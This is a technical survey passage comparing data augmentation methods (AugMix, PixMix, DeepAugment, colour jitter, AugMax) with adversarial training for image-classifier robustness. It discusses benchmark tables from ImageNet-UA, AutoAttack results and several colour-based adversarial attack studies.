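Neither group certified hue or saturation. Certifying hue looks feasible, since turning the colour wheel by 20 degrees and then by 30 is the same as turning it by 50. ReColorAdv is much harder to certify. Applying two of its grids in succession generally gives a recolouring that no single grid can represent, so the theorem does not apply directly.

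Even if it did, there would be too many settings. When several settings change at once, the limit applies to the length of the combined change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving all 46,875 grid values by 0.1, the most that ReColorAdv allows in RGB, gives a length of about 21.7. With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, certifying that change with independent noise on each value would take a standard deviation of about 17, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would make any picture unrecognisable.

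## Augmented classifiers under optimized attacks

AugMix and DeepAugment make a ResNet-50 more accurate under random image alterations, but an attacker who optimizes the same alterations still fools it on almost every image. Kaufmann and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy on the same networks in the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA. Adversarially trained networks were less accurate than augmented ones under random alterations but several times more accurate under optimized ones.

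The optimized score, UA2, is the average accuracy under the benchmark's eight main attacks at medium strength. The random score uses the same effects with unoptimized settings.

| ResNet-50 training | Accuracy, random settings | Accuracy, optimized settings (UA2) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 1.6% | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% | 65.7 |
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 3.0% | 61.1 |
| Mixup | 59.9% | 4.8% | 69.2 |
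| Adversarial, L-infinity bound 8/255 | 40.6% | 10.0% | 85.1 |
| Adversarial, L2 bound 5 | 43.2% | 13.9% | 89.0 |

An L2 bound limits the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or many values slightly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 change of 5 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image changes each value by about 3/255.

Out of 1,000 test images, the AugMix network classifies 591 correctly under random settings and 35 under optimized ones. The L2-trained network gets fewer right under random settings, 432, but more under optimized ones, 139. AugMix's gain of 1.9 points over ordinary training is very small for a defence, but it is probably real, since repeating the attack from different random starting points changed the ordinary network's score by only about 0.1 points.

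### Why the ranking reverses

Adversarial training does poorly under random settings mainly because it lowers clean accuracy. The L2-trained network classifies 56.1% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. It keeps 77% of that accuracy under random settings, while the ordinary network keeps 73% of its own. Under optimized settings, the L2-trained network keeps 25% and the ordinary network keeps 2%. This comparison may slightly overstate the L2-trained network's robustness, because the unaltered images it classifies correctly are probably the easier ones.

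By contrast, augmentation corrects many common failures with little or no loss of clean accuracy, and this raises the random score by four or five points. Most of the rare failures remain, and the attacker finds them by following the gradient.

Adversarial training trains the network on the most harmful pixel change the search can find at each step, which probably makes it less sensitive to small changes in general. That would explain why the L2-trained network scored 39.7% on the JPEG attack, which makes many small changes to the compressed form of an image, while the ordinary network scored 0.0%. This attack accounts for more than a third of the L2-trained network's UA2 score, but without it the network would still average 10.2%, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary network.

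Across the six networks, the ones with better corruption scores tend to do better under random settings (a correlation of 0.93) and worse under optimized ones (0.82). The two adversarially trained networks produce most of the second correlation. (The caption of the published table links corruption scores to optimized attacks, but the main text and the numbers link them to random settings.)

Even among the augmentations, a corruption score predicts robustness to attacks poorly. DeepAugment has the best mCE of the three in the table but the lowest UA2. The mismatch is larger for CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and mixes their labels in proportion. It improved mCE by only 0.4 points in the PixMix experiments, yet reached a UA2 of 6.0% in a separate comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues.

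In that comparison, DeepAugment and AugMix together scored 1.8%, less than a point above the 1.0% for ordinary training. That baseline is lower than the earlier 1.6%, so the result does not show that the combination is worse than either method alone.

PixMix did better on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, with a UA2 of 15.0%. An ordinary network scored 7.4% and an adversarially trained one 39.8%, although both were larger than the PixMix network. PixMix helps more when combined with adversarial training, but on its own it lets attacks succeed on most images.

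### Colour and texture in the benchmark

Of the eight attacks, Kaleidoscope, Glitch and Wood are the most clearly relevant to colour and texture. Gabor, which covers the image with streaky noise, also adds texture. JPEG can change colours as a side effect, and Pixel averages them within blocks to imitate a low-quality picture. Elastic, which warps the image, and Snow have little to do with colour or texture.

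| ResNet-50 training | Wood | Glitch | Kaleidoscope | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| CutMix | 15.5% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity bound 8/255 | 23.9% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 13.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 bound 5 | 19.4% | 12.2% | 0.3% | 10.6% |

Adversarial training on pixel changes also helps against wood grain and shifted colour channels, but not against Kaleidoscope's coloured polygons. The polygons defeat all four networks but barely hinder people.

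Kaufmann and colleagues give no such breakdown for AugMix or DeepAugment, but the two classifiers' overall scores limit how accurate they could be on Wood, Glitch and Kaleidoscope. AugMix's accuracies on the eight attacks add up to 28 percentage points, so it could average at most 9.3% on those three, even if it got every image wrong under the other five. The same calculation gives DeepAugment at most 8.0%.

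HSV and Texture, the two attacks closest to colour jitter and Stylized ImageNet, do not count towards UA2. They are among eleven extra attacks meant for tuning defences and for fuller tests. The published tables contain no separate scores for either.

A more recent experiment suggests that robustness to one set of colours may not extend to another. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50s on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric masks. The networks coped with masks of new shapes but failed on masks in new colours, even though those masks had not been optimized to fool them.

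### A more favourable earlier result

AugMix looked much better in the second version of the ImageNet-UA paper, which preceded the 2023 version. There, Kang, Sun and colleagues reported that AugMix raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2, while Stylized ImageNet raised it to 14.6. Training a bigger network on about a billion images gave a smaller gain than AugMix, from 13.4 to 19.0. The researchers hoped that defences without adversarial training would prove "a promising avenue toward adversarial robustness".

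These scores are on a different scale from UA2. For an attack *A* at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆, the second version defines

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack. ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against the same attack achieves, so a network that scores 100 does as well as one whose trainers knew the attack in advance. The overall score, mUAR, averages the scores for six attacks: Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow, Gabor and an attack with an L1 bound, which limits the sum of all pixel changes.

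Scaling by ATA makes AugMix's gain look larger because ATA is always below 100%. For Snow, the six ATA values (84.0, 81.1, 77.7, 65.6, 59.5 and 41.2) average 68.2%, so AugMix's Snow score of 24.7 corresponds to an average accuracy of 16.8%. Converting all six scores the same way gives an average accuracy of 9.0% for ordinary training and 15.9% for AugMix. The ten-point gain in mUAR is therefore a gain of about seven points in accuracy.

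The range of strengths also raises the scores, because it includes mild attacks. At the weakest setting of each attack, an adversarially trained network does almost as well as on unaltered images, and an undefended network can withstand some of these attacks too. For example, the ordinary network's Elastic score of 24.9 means that its six accuracies add up to about 100 points, which could be 80% at the weakest strength, 20% at the next and zero at the other four. UA2, by contrast, uses only the medium strength.

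Testing over a range of attack strengths is still sensible. OpenAI warned in its 2019 announcement of the method that too narrow a range can reverse the conclusions. But an average over strengths can hide complete failure at the higher ones.

The attacks in the second version were also targeted. For each image, the search ran for 200 steps towards one randomly chosen wrong class, whereas the 2023 attacks succeed with any wrong class. It is much easier to make a classifier mistake one breed of terrier for another than for a teapot, but a targeted search can exploit this only if the randomly chosen class is a similar one.

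The second version also used only every tenth ImageNet class, 100 in all, which removed many lookalikes. The networks had learned all 1,000 classes, but the researchers ruled out the other 900 as answers. This raised the ordinary ResNet-50's clean accuracy from about 76% on the full set to 94.2%, so an attacker had to overcome a larger lead for the correct class on many images.

All four differences raise the scores of networks without adversarial training. AugMix more than doubled the ordinary score in the 2023 version and raised it by three quarters in the second version. Compared with the gain from adversarial training with an L2 bound, however, AugMix's gain was smaller in the 2023 version, at 15%, than in the second version, at 27%. In the second version, this adversarial training raised mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7. The comparison is rough because the adversarially trained networks in that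 version had learned only the 100 classes.

The individual scores give little evidence about recolouring, since none of the six attacks is mainly a change of colour.

| Attack | Ordinary | Stylized ImageNet | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 34.3 |
| Elastic | 24.9 | 26.0 | 38.8 |
| JPEG | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fog | 15.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |
| Snow | 11.9 | 12.5 | 24.7 |
| Gabor | 4.9 | 8.1 | 11.1 |

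Stylized ImageNet helped most against Gabor, which makes sense for a method meant to reduce reliance on texture, but the score was still very low. AugMix helped against every attack except JPEG.

The 2023 scores better reflect what a determined attacker can do. The second version is more useful for comparing networks that would all score close to zero against a strong attack. AugMix clearly improves on ordinary training in that version.

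### PixMix against small pixel changes

Hendrycks and colleagues tested PixMix on five safety measures, including resistance to attacks. They ran PGD for 20 steps with an L-infinity bound of 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit.

| Training | CIFAR-10 error under attack | CIFAR-100 error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | 96.8% |
| AutoAugment | 95.1% | 98.1% |
| AugMix without consistency loss | 86.8% | 95.6% |
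| PixMix | 82.1% | 92.9% |

PixMix raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 8.7% to 17.9%, while AutoAugment lowered it to 4.9%. AutoAugment did improve accuracy on clean and corrupted images.

On ImageNet, the same attack reduced the accuracy of every model they tested to zero. This result presumably excludes adversarially trained networks, because in Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 trained with a bound of 8/255 kept 46.8% accuracy at this limit.

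Hendrycks and colleagues also varied the pictures that PixMix mixes into CIFAR-100 images, which shows how little a corruption score can reveal about attacks.

| What PixMix mixes in | Error on corrupted images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 50.0% | 96.8% |
| Altered copies of the photograph | 34.1% | 96.7% |
| Fractals and feature visualizations | 31.1% | 94.2% |
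| Both of these | 30.5% | 92.9% |
| Feature visualizations of the network in training | 31.4% | 90.6% |

Mixing in altered copies lowered the error on corrupted images by almost 16 points but the error under attack by only 0.1. The patterned pictures account for nearly all of PixMix's resistance. The best result came from feature visualizations recomputed for the network as it trained. As in adversarial training, these added pictures depend on the network's current state, but they are not chosen to cause mistakes. Recomputing them is much slower than using a fixed collection, and the attack still succeeded on nine images in ten.

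### A retest from 2025

Yoo and Yoon tested a wider set of augmentations against PGD. They too used pixel changes rather than colour attacks, with both L2 and L-infinity bounds. The figures are error rates under attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, L2 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | ImageNet, L2 | ImageNet, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.7% | 98.5% | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| AugMix | 70.7% | 99.6% | 76.1% | 99.7% |
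| RandAugment | 76.3% | 99.9% | 76.1% | 99.7% |
| PixMix | 65.2% | 99.5% | 75.4% | 99.6% |
| DeepAugment | 91.1% | 100.0% | 75.4% | 99.6% |
| StyleAug | 91.1% | 100.0% | 87.7% | 99.9% |

The results agree with the earlier ones on the main point. PixMix and AugMix helped against the L2 attack on CIFAR-10, but no augmentation lowered error on ImageNet by as much as one point. Against the L-infinity attack on CIFAR-10, every augmentation did slightly worse than ordinary training.

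Yoo and Yoon interpret their results more favourably. They argue that an augmentation improves robustness if it sometimes produces images very close to the original, because the network then learns to keep its loss low throughout the region around the original. DeepAugment and StyleAug hardly ever produce such images on CIFAR, and both did badly there.

But the theory fits PixMix less well. On CIFAR-100, about 10% of AugMix's images fell within a short distance of the original, compared with 0.1% of PixMix's, yet PixMix did better under the L2 attack. Training on random images near the original can also miss the nearby images that fool the classifier. The near-total failures under the L-infinity attack suggest that many such images remain.

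*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) likewise describes AugMix on its own as not robust to adversarial examples.

### When a weak attack makes a network look strong

Measured accuracy under attack can be too high because the search for damaging changes was poor. DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled photographs, is an example. It resists unoptimized changes unusually well. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 models on alterations that included simple colour changes, corruptions and artistic renderings, and the largest DINOv2 had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%.

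DINOv2 also had the highest UA2 in the 2023 benchmark, 27.7%, and kept 15.3% accuracy under ordinary PGD with a bound of 4/255. In the main published comparison, no other network without adversarial training kept more than 0.5%. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore tried stronger searches on DINOv2, and on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for comparison.

| Attack | Limit | DINOv2 (large) | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
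|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 16.7% | 46.8% |
| PGD | 4/255 | 15.3% | 38.9% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 14.4% | 23.9% |
| APGD | 4/255 | 0.8% | 37.9% |
| APGD plus targeted APGD | 4/255 | 0.0% | 33.8% |

The PGD results already suggested that the attack was getting stuck on DINOv2 rather than running out of harmful changes. Quadrupling the limit gives an attacker far more harmful changes to choose from, and it halved the ResNet-50's accuracy, but DINOv2's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points.

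APGD uses the same kind of gradient as PGD but adjusts its step size during the search. With the same loss, it reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 0.8%, from 15.3% under PGD. Most of DINOv2's apparent robustness therefore came from how PGD took its steps, not from a lack of useful gradients. Targeted APGD, which aims at particular wrong classes, made DINOv2 misclassify the few remaining images. The ResNet-50 lost only about five percentage points in total, so most of its robustness was real.

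Both searches are part of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes three of them as having full access to the network and one as having none. That one, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly under every attack. Kaufmann and colleagues ran only the two APGD attacks, but the score was already zero, so the other two could not have lowered it.

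Square Attack guards against gradient masking, in which a network's gradients give an attacker no useful direction even though harmful changes exist. Extreme confidence in the correct class can cause this. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to one minus the probability the network gives that class. At a probability of 0.999999999, that factor is one billionth, and rounding errors can be larger than the gradient. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it may then move in almost random directions.

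Comparing attacks can sometimes reveal masking. An attacker who can use gradients should do at least as well as one who cannot, so something is wrong if the gradient-free attack does better. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found this pattern in two earlier defences.

These problems affect some augmentation results more than others. AugMix's UA2 on ImageNet is only 3.5%, so a better search could hardly change the conclusion. PixMix's results on CIFAR-10, 17.9% under pixel changes and a UA2 of 15.0%, are less certain because both rely on PGD with a fixed step size. DINOv2 fell from a similar score to zero under APGD. PixMix might keep more of its accuracy, but it would have to be tested with a stronger attack.

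Some recent work uses even weaker tests, such as the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's signs. *S²-FracMix* (2026) reports an error of 72.5% under this attack, compared with 88.2% for CutMix. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had no accuracy left after 20 steps of PGD, so surviving one step is weak evidence of robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that such scores are highly sensitive to the attack's settings.

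## Colour augmentation tested against colour attacks

Training on random colour changes protects a classifier well when the attacker uses the same kind of change and has few settings to choose from. In the hardest test of this kind, the attacker had up to 1,000 tries per image, and a CIFAR-10 network trained on random colour changes kept 69.1% accuracy, compared with 5.7% for an ordinary network. Much less evidence exists on attacks that use other kinds of colour change or follow gradients.

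A test is most informative when the attacker can test images on the defended network itself. It also matters whether the attack's colours and range match those used in training.

### Random mixtures of the colour channels

The weakest attacker makes one random colour change per image and never checks the network's answer. Kantipudi, Dubey and Chakraborty (2020), in *Color Channel Perturbation Attacks for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, call their method an attack, but it works in this way. It replaces each colour channel with a random mixture of red, green and blue. The new red value is

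$$R' = s\,\frac{\alpha_r R+\alpha_g G+\alpha_b B}{3}+b$$

Green and blue follow the same formula with their own weights, so nine random numbers between 0 and 1 determine the change for the whole image. The scale *s* and the offset *b* are fixed for each dataset (2 and 0 for CIFAR-10). For example, the orange pixel from earlier (217, 118, 33) becomes a dull pink (155, 117, 114) when the weights are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 for red, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 for green, and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9 for blue.

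The researchers did not optimize the weights, so the experiment measures average-case accuracy. They tested three networks on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, Caltech256 (257 categories of larger photographs) and TinyImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels). They then retrained the networks with randomly mixed images added to the training set. The table shows results averaged over the three networks.

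| Dataset | Ordinary, clean images | Ordinary, mixed channels | Retrained, clean images | Retrained, mixed channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 70.0% | 90.7% | 89.5% |
| Caltech256 | 60.7% | 36.1% | 60.0% | 54.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 54.8% | 24.0% | 55.6% | 47.1% |

Retraining recovered at least three quarters of the lost accuracy on all three datasets. It lowered clean accuracy by two points on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on the other two.

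Some of the damage on Caltech256 and TinyImageNet probably comes from lower contrast rather than from colour. On both datasets, *s* is 1 and *b* is 30, so a grey pixel of value *v* becomes *v*/2 + 30 on average, which halves the contrast.

The TinyImageNet networks had trained with changes to brightness and contrast, but the mixtures still cut their accuracy by more than half. On CIFAR-10, only the ResNet had trained with random shifts of the colour channels, and it lost the least accuracy, 14 points compared with 18 and 36 for the other two. The networks also differ in design, so this is only weak evidence that training with related colour changes helps.

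In a second version of the test, Kantipudi and colleagues applied the same mixture to every test image, and repeated this for 30 mixtures. The lowest of the 30 accuracies is what an attacker could achieve by picking the worst mixture. For an ordinary DenseNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 78.0% to 37.8%. After retraining, it ranged only from 89.5% to 88.2%, so picking the worst mixture barely helped the attacker. Retraining worked less well for a VGG network on Caltech256, where accuracy still ranged from 45.2% to 31.0%.

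The paper also states that training on standard adversarial examples makes networks worse at handling mixed channels, but its supplementary figures only partly support this. Two of the nine networks got worse, including the CIFAR-10 ResNet, which fell from 77.6% to 64.3%. The other seven improved, some only slightly, and one DenseNet rose from 38.6% to 52.2%. The adversarial examples were also mild, since an ordinary VGG network still classified 82.6% of them correctly on CIFAR-10. The experiment therefore gives little indication of what full adversarial training would do.

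### One harmful recipe for a whole test set

*Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (Volpi and Murino, 2019) added a search over chains of three or five operations, such as raising the contrast or weakening the blue channel. The attack applies the same chain to every test image. Each step can use any of 211 combinations of operation and strength, which gives about nine million chains of three.

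The search imitates evolution:

1. Start with ten random chains and measure the network's accuracy under each.
2. Select chains at random, favouring those that cause the most errors.
3. Join the beginning of one selected chain to the end of another.
4. Replace about a tenth of the operations at random, then test the new chains and repeat.

A run of 100 rounds takes about 1,000 tests and needs no gradients. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, about 300 tests were enough to find a chain more harmful than 99.9% of random ones.

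The evolutionary search helped the attacker more when the chains were longer. On a face-detection program with 87.8% accuracy, 15,000 random chains of three operations lowered accuracy to 78.9%, and the search lowered it to 70.5%. With chains of five operations, random chains lowered accuracy to 51.6%, and the search lowered it to 17.4%.

Volpi and Murino compared two defences. One trains on random chains from the collection the attacker uses. The other repeatedly runs the evolutionary search on the partly trained network and adds each harmful chain it finds to the training alterations. CamVid, the last dataset in the table, consists of street scenes and is scored by the share of pixels labelled correctly.

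| Test | Ordinary training | Random chains | Searched chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| MNIST, evolutionary attack | 12.2% | 92.7% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.6% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10, random search | 72.4% | 89.9% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10, evolutionary attack | 56.5% | 86.2% | 91.3% |
| CamVid, clean | 86.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| CamVid, evolutionary attack | 31.1% | 81.1% | 82.2% |

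Random training removed most of the damage on all three datasets and barely affected clean accuracy. The attacker searched for new attacks against the defended networks, so the gains are not a result of testing only on images that fooled an older network. Searched chains helped further on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but made little difference on CamVid.

The test's main weakness is that one chain has to work for every image. An attacker who could choose a different chain for each image would do at least as much damage and probably much more. The search also doesn't check whether people can still recognise the images. It only limits the strength and number of operations, so a few of the failures may involve images that nobody could identify.

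### A thousand tries per image

Hosseini and Poovendran used random search over hue and saturation to choose a separate colour change for each image. As a defence, they trained a network on the original CIFAR-10 images and on randomly shifted copies, with hues from the whole colour wheel and saturation shifts of any size.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after up to 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
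| Ordinary | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Adversarial (small pixel changes) | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| Random hue and saturation shifts | 89.9% | 69.1% |

This is the best direct evidence that colour augmentation can raise worst-case accuracy. The attacker could test every image on the defended network, and the attack used only shifts within the training range. Adversarial training on pixel changes barely helped here, although it beat augmentation by a wide margin on ImageNet-UA.

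The defence still failed on about 23% of the images the network had classified correctly. The colours that caused these failures were all within the range sampled during training, so covering that range was not enough to prevent the failures.

A stronger search would probably find more failures, because even a regular grid of 1,000 tries would cover only about 32 values each of hue and saturation, with hues 11 degrees apart. Still, the earlier arithmetic for 1,000 random tries suggests that fewer than 0.3% of shifts are harmful for most of the images that survived.

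Hosseini and Poovendran expected the network to remain vulnerable to other kinds of alteration. When Volpi and Murino ran the same attack on MNIST, it hardly affected any of their networks. Even the ordinary ones scored 97.9%, probably because the shape of a digit matters far more than its colour.

All three studies tested random colour training on CIFAR-10, which allows a rough comparison. The next table gives accuracy under attack as a share of each network's clean accuracy.

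| Attacker's search | Ordinary network | Trained on random colours |
|---|---|---|
| One random mixture per image | 76% | 99% |
| One searched chain for all images | 60% | 91% |
| Up to 1,000 random shifts per image | 6% | 77% |

Training on random colour changes helped against all three attacks, but it left more failures against the attacks that did more damage to the ordinary network. The attacks also change colour in different ways, so the attacker's search explains only part of this pattern.

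### Coloured light and coloured film

Results were worse in a test on face recognition. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) introduced AdvColor, an attack that shines coloured light on a printed photograph of a face to fool anti-spoofing software, which is supposed to tell a printed face from a live one. The lamp and tripod cost less than $38. Purple light worked particularly well, and in the best arrangement 96% of the photographs fooled the software.

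Six existing defences trained on a mixture of clean and coloured images still misclassified between 44% and 58% of coloured images. Two other defences, trained only on clean images, misclassified 40% and 47%, so adding coloured images brought no visible benefit. This is weak evidence against colour augmentation, because all six methods combined it with another technique, such as removing noise or adversarial training. Anti-spoofing may also depend on small colour differences between paper and skin, which coloured light could hide.

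A seventh defence, ColorAT, trained a network on the most harmful colour the researchers could find for each batch of images. The network misclassified only 19% of existing coloured images. When AdvColor was run against it directly, the attack needed more tries but still fooled it 85% of the time. Testing only on existing coloured images would have greatly overstated the defence's strength.

The same problem may affect *Adversarial Color Film* (2022), which tints images as a coloured film would. After retraining on tinted images, a ResNet-50 classified more than 95% of adversarial samples correctly. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies only about 76% of unaltered ImageNet test images correctly, so these samples must have been unusually easy for the retrained network. It may have trained on the same photographs or very similar ones. The result shows that the network learned to handle those tints,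 but not that it would withstand a new search for adversarial tints.

Standard colour jitter could not have produced the tints in either study. All four of its adjustments leave grey pixels grey, but purple light turns them purple, and the mixed channels in Kantipudi and colleagues' experiment usually give them a colour too. A defender who expects coloured light would need to add random tints to the training images.

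### Stylized ImageNet and transferred attacks

Training on restyled images gave almost no protection against colour attacks in a recent comparison. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs to fool a vision transformer. They then tested the altered images on other networks, including a ResNet trained on Stylized ImageNet and a "debiased" ResNet-50 trained to use both shape and texture without relying too heavily on either. The figures are the share of images misclassified.

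| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Stylized ImageNet | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Random hue and saturation search | 49.7% | 49.6% | 35.1% |
| ColorFool | 35.7% | 35.0% | 20.3% |
| cAdv | 26.1% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| tAdv (texture) | 25.8% | 25.4% | 16.4% |
| Natural Color Fool | 50.6% | 47.5% | 34.4% |

Stylized ImageNet reduced errors by less than one point for four of the five attacks. It did not help against tAdv, although that attack changes texture. The network was probably the version whose training ended with a round on ordinary photographs, since its clean error is so low. That round may have undone some of the repainting's effect.

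Under attack, the debiased network made 29% to 43% fewer errors than the ordinary one, so changing how a network uses texture can help against transferred colour changes. Some of this advantage comes from the debiased network being more accurate even before the attack.

These results are weak evidence of how the defended networks would perform against an attacker who can search against them directly. When Jiang and colleagues ran cAdv directly on the ordinary ResNet-50, it caused errors on 97.2% of images, compared with 26.1% when they made the adversarial images using the transformer and then tested them on the ResNet-50. They did not report direct attacks on the stylized or debiased networks.

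### Missing tests

None of these studies uses ReColorAdv, ColorFool or cAdv against a classifier trained with colour jitter, AugMix or PixMix. Such a test may exist elsewhere, but the best-known papers on colour attacks mainly test other defences. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* tests ReColorAdv against adversarial training and greyscale conversion. Shamsabadi and colleagues test ColorFool against filters that clean up the image before classification, such as JPEG compression. The eleven defences in *Natural Color Fool* are all forms of adversarial training or image processing.

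*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) includes attacks that would be well suited to testing colour augmentation. They change the hue, saturation, brightness or contrast of images separately to attack ImageNet classifiers, but the paper compares ordinary training only with forms of adversarial training.

| Training | Clean | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
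| Ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 72.5% | 69.2% | 71.8% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity bound | 62.4% | 38.1% | 58.4% | 53.6% | 55.9% |

The hue attack lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 25 points, while the other three lowered it by four to seven. Colour jitter could therefore help most against the hue attack, if its range is wide enough. Adversarial training on pixel changes gave lower accuracy under all four attacks.

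Tests with random colours cannot show whether augmentation defends against optimized colour attacks, even when researchers call the tests attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues, for example, drew hues from the whole colour wheel and multiplied saturation and contrast by factors between 0.1 and 1.9. Those ranges are wider than in most colour jitter, but they still chose the settings at random.

Colour jitter may do poorly against cAdv. Bhattad and colleagues found that their attack often creates patches that differ in colour from their surroundings but have the same brightness. They suspect that ImageNet classifiers have never seen such patches, because colours in natural photographs mostly change at the edges of objects. Colour jitter cannot add such patches to a plain wall, because it changes every pixel in the same way. PixMix can add new patches of colour, but its fractals usually change the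 brightness as well.

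## Choosing the hardest augmentation and adding adversarial training

Random augmentation misses rare harmful colours, while adversarial training on pixel changes lowers clean accuracy and helps little against some colour attacks. Several methods try to combine their strengths. Some replace the random alteration with one chosen to mislead the network in its current state. Others run ordinary adversarial training on augmented images.

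Whether augmentation helps adversarial training depends on the attack. Adding PixMix raised average accuracy under ImageNet-UA's varied attacks by six to eight points on CIFAR-10, but adding AugMix, AutoAugment or RandAugment in the usual way lowered accuracy under small pixel changes.

### Keeping the worst of several draws

The simplest way to find a hard alteration is to draw *k* random ones, compute the loss on each, and train only on the one with the highest loss. The objective then lies between ordinary augmentation and a full search. Here are the three, in the earlier notation:

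$$\text{Random draw:}\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim r}\,L(\theta, a(x), y)\Big]$$

$$\text{Worst of } k\text{:}\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{a_1,\dots,a_k\sim r}\,\max_{i\le k} L(\theta, a_i(x), y)\Big]$$

$$\text{Full search:}\quad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{a\in S} L(\theta, a(x), y)\Big]$$

With *k* = 1, the two objectives are the same. As *k* grows, the second approaches the worst case over everything the augmentation can draw.

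In the earlier example, the loss was 0.105 for most colours and 2.3 for the harmful 1%, so the average loss in random training was 0.127. If training uses the worst of ten draws instead, a harmful colour turns up 9.6% of the time and the average rises to about 0.315. Correcting the failure would therefore reduce the average loss by almost ten times as much as in random training. But if only one colour in a million is harmful, the reduction would be only about 0.00002, even with the worst of ten draws.

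Computing ten losses to pick one image also makes training take about four times as much computation, assuming a training step takes three times as much as classifying an image. For rare failures, following the gradient is a better use of that computation. Volpi and Murino also use evolutionary search to look for hard alterations, but they choose one chain for the whole collection.

### Optimizing the mixture

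Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, apply gradient search to part of AugMix. Their method still draws the operations at random, but it then searches for the most harmful way to blend the results:

1. Run the image through three random chains of operations, as in AugMix.
2. Start from random blending weights.
3. Follow the gradient for five steps on ImageNet, or ten on smaller images, to find weights that raise the loss.
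4. Train on the resulting image and on the original, with a consistency loss that also includes an ordinary AugMix version.

If *x*\* is the hardest blend and *x̃* the ordinary AugMix version, the loss for one image is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(\theta,x^{*},y)+L(\theta,x,y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(x;\,\tilde{x};\,x^{*})$$

JS compares the network's predictions for the three images, as before.

The search can change only the three chain weights, which must add up to 1, and the share given to the original. In the earlier example, AugMix's random weights left the cat's orange pixel a slightly duller orange. AugMax could put all the weight on the solarized copy and turn the pixel dark green. It is still limited to colours within the range of the original and the three altered copies, so an attacker who can choose any colour has many options that AugMax cannot produce.

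Hard blends differ so much from ordinary images that AugMax also has to change the network. Most image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which rescale internal signals using their average and spread over a batch of images. AugMax uses separate batch normalization for original and hard images, and it normalizes half of the signals image by image. Adding these layers to AugMix raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 89.0% to 89.7%, and then switching to AugMax raised it to 90.7%.

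The gain was smaller on ImageNet-C, where a ResNet-18's mCE fell from 83.1 with AugMix to 82.6 with AugMax. Clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points. AugMax took about twice as long per pass as ordinary training, while adversarial training took 14 times as long.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving the search more control. These results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

| What the search chooses during training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
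|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 78.0% | 48.5% |
| Nothing (AugMix) | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Blending weights (AugMax) | 78.5% | 64.0% |
| Settings of the operations, such as rotation angles | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| Both settings and weights | 56.6% | 38.7% |
| Pixel changes (adversarial training) | 60.9% | 47.7% |
| Pixel changes, with AugMix images added | 61.7% | 51.4% |

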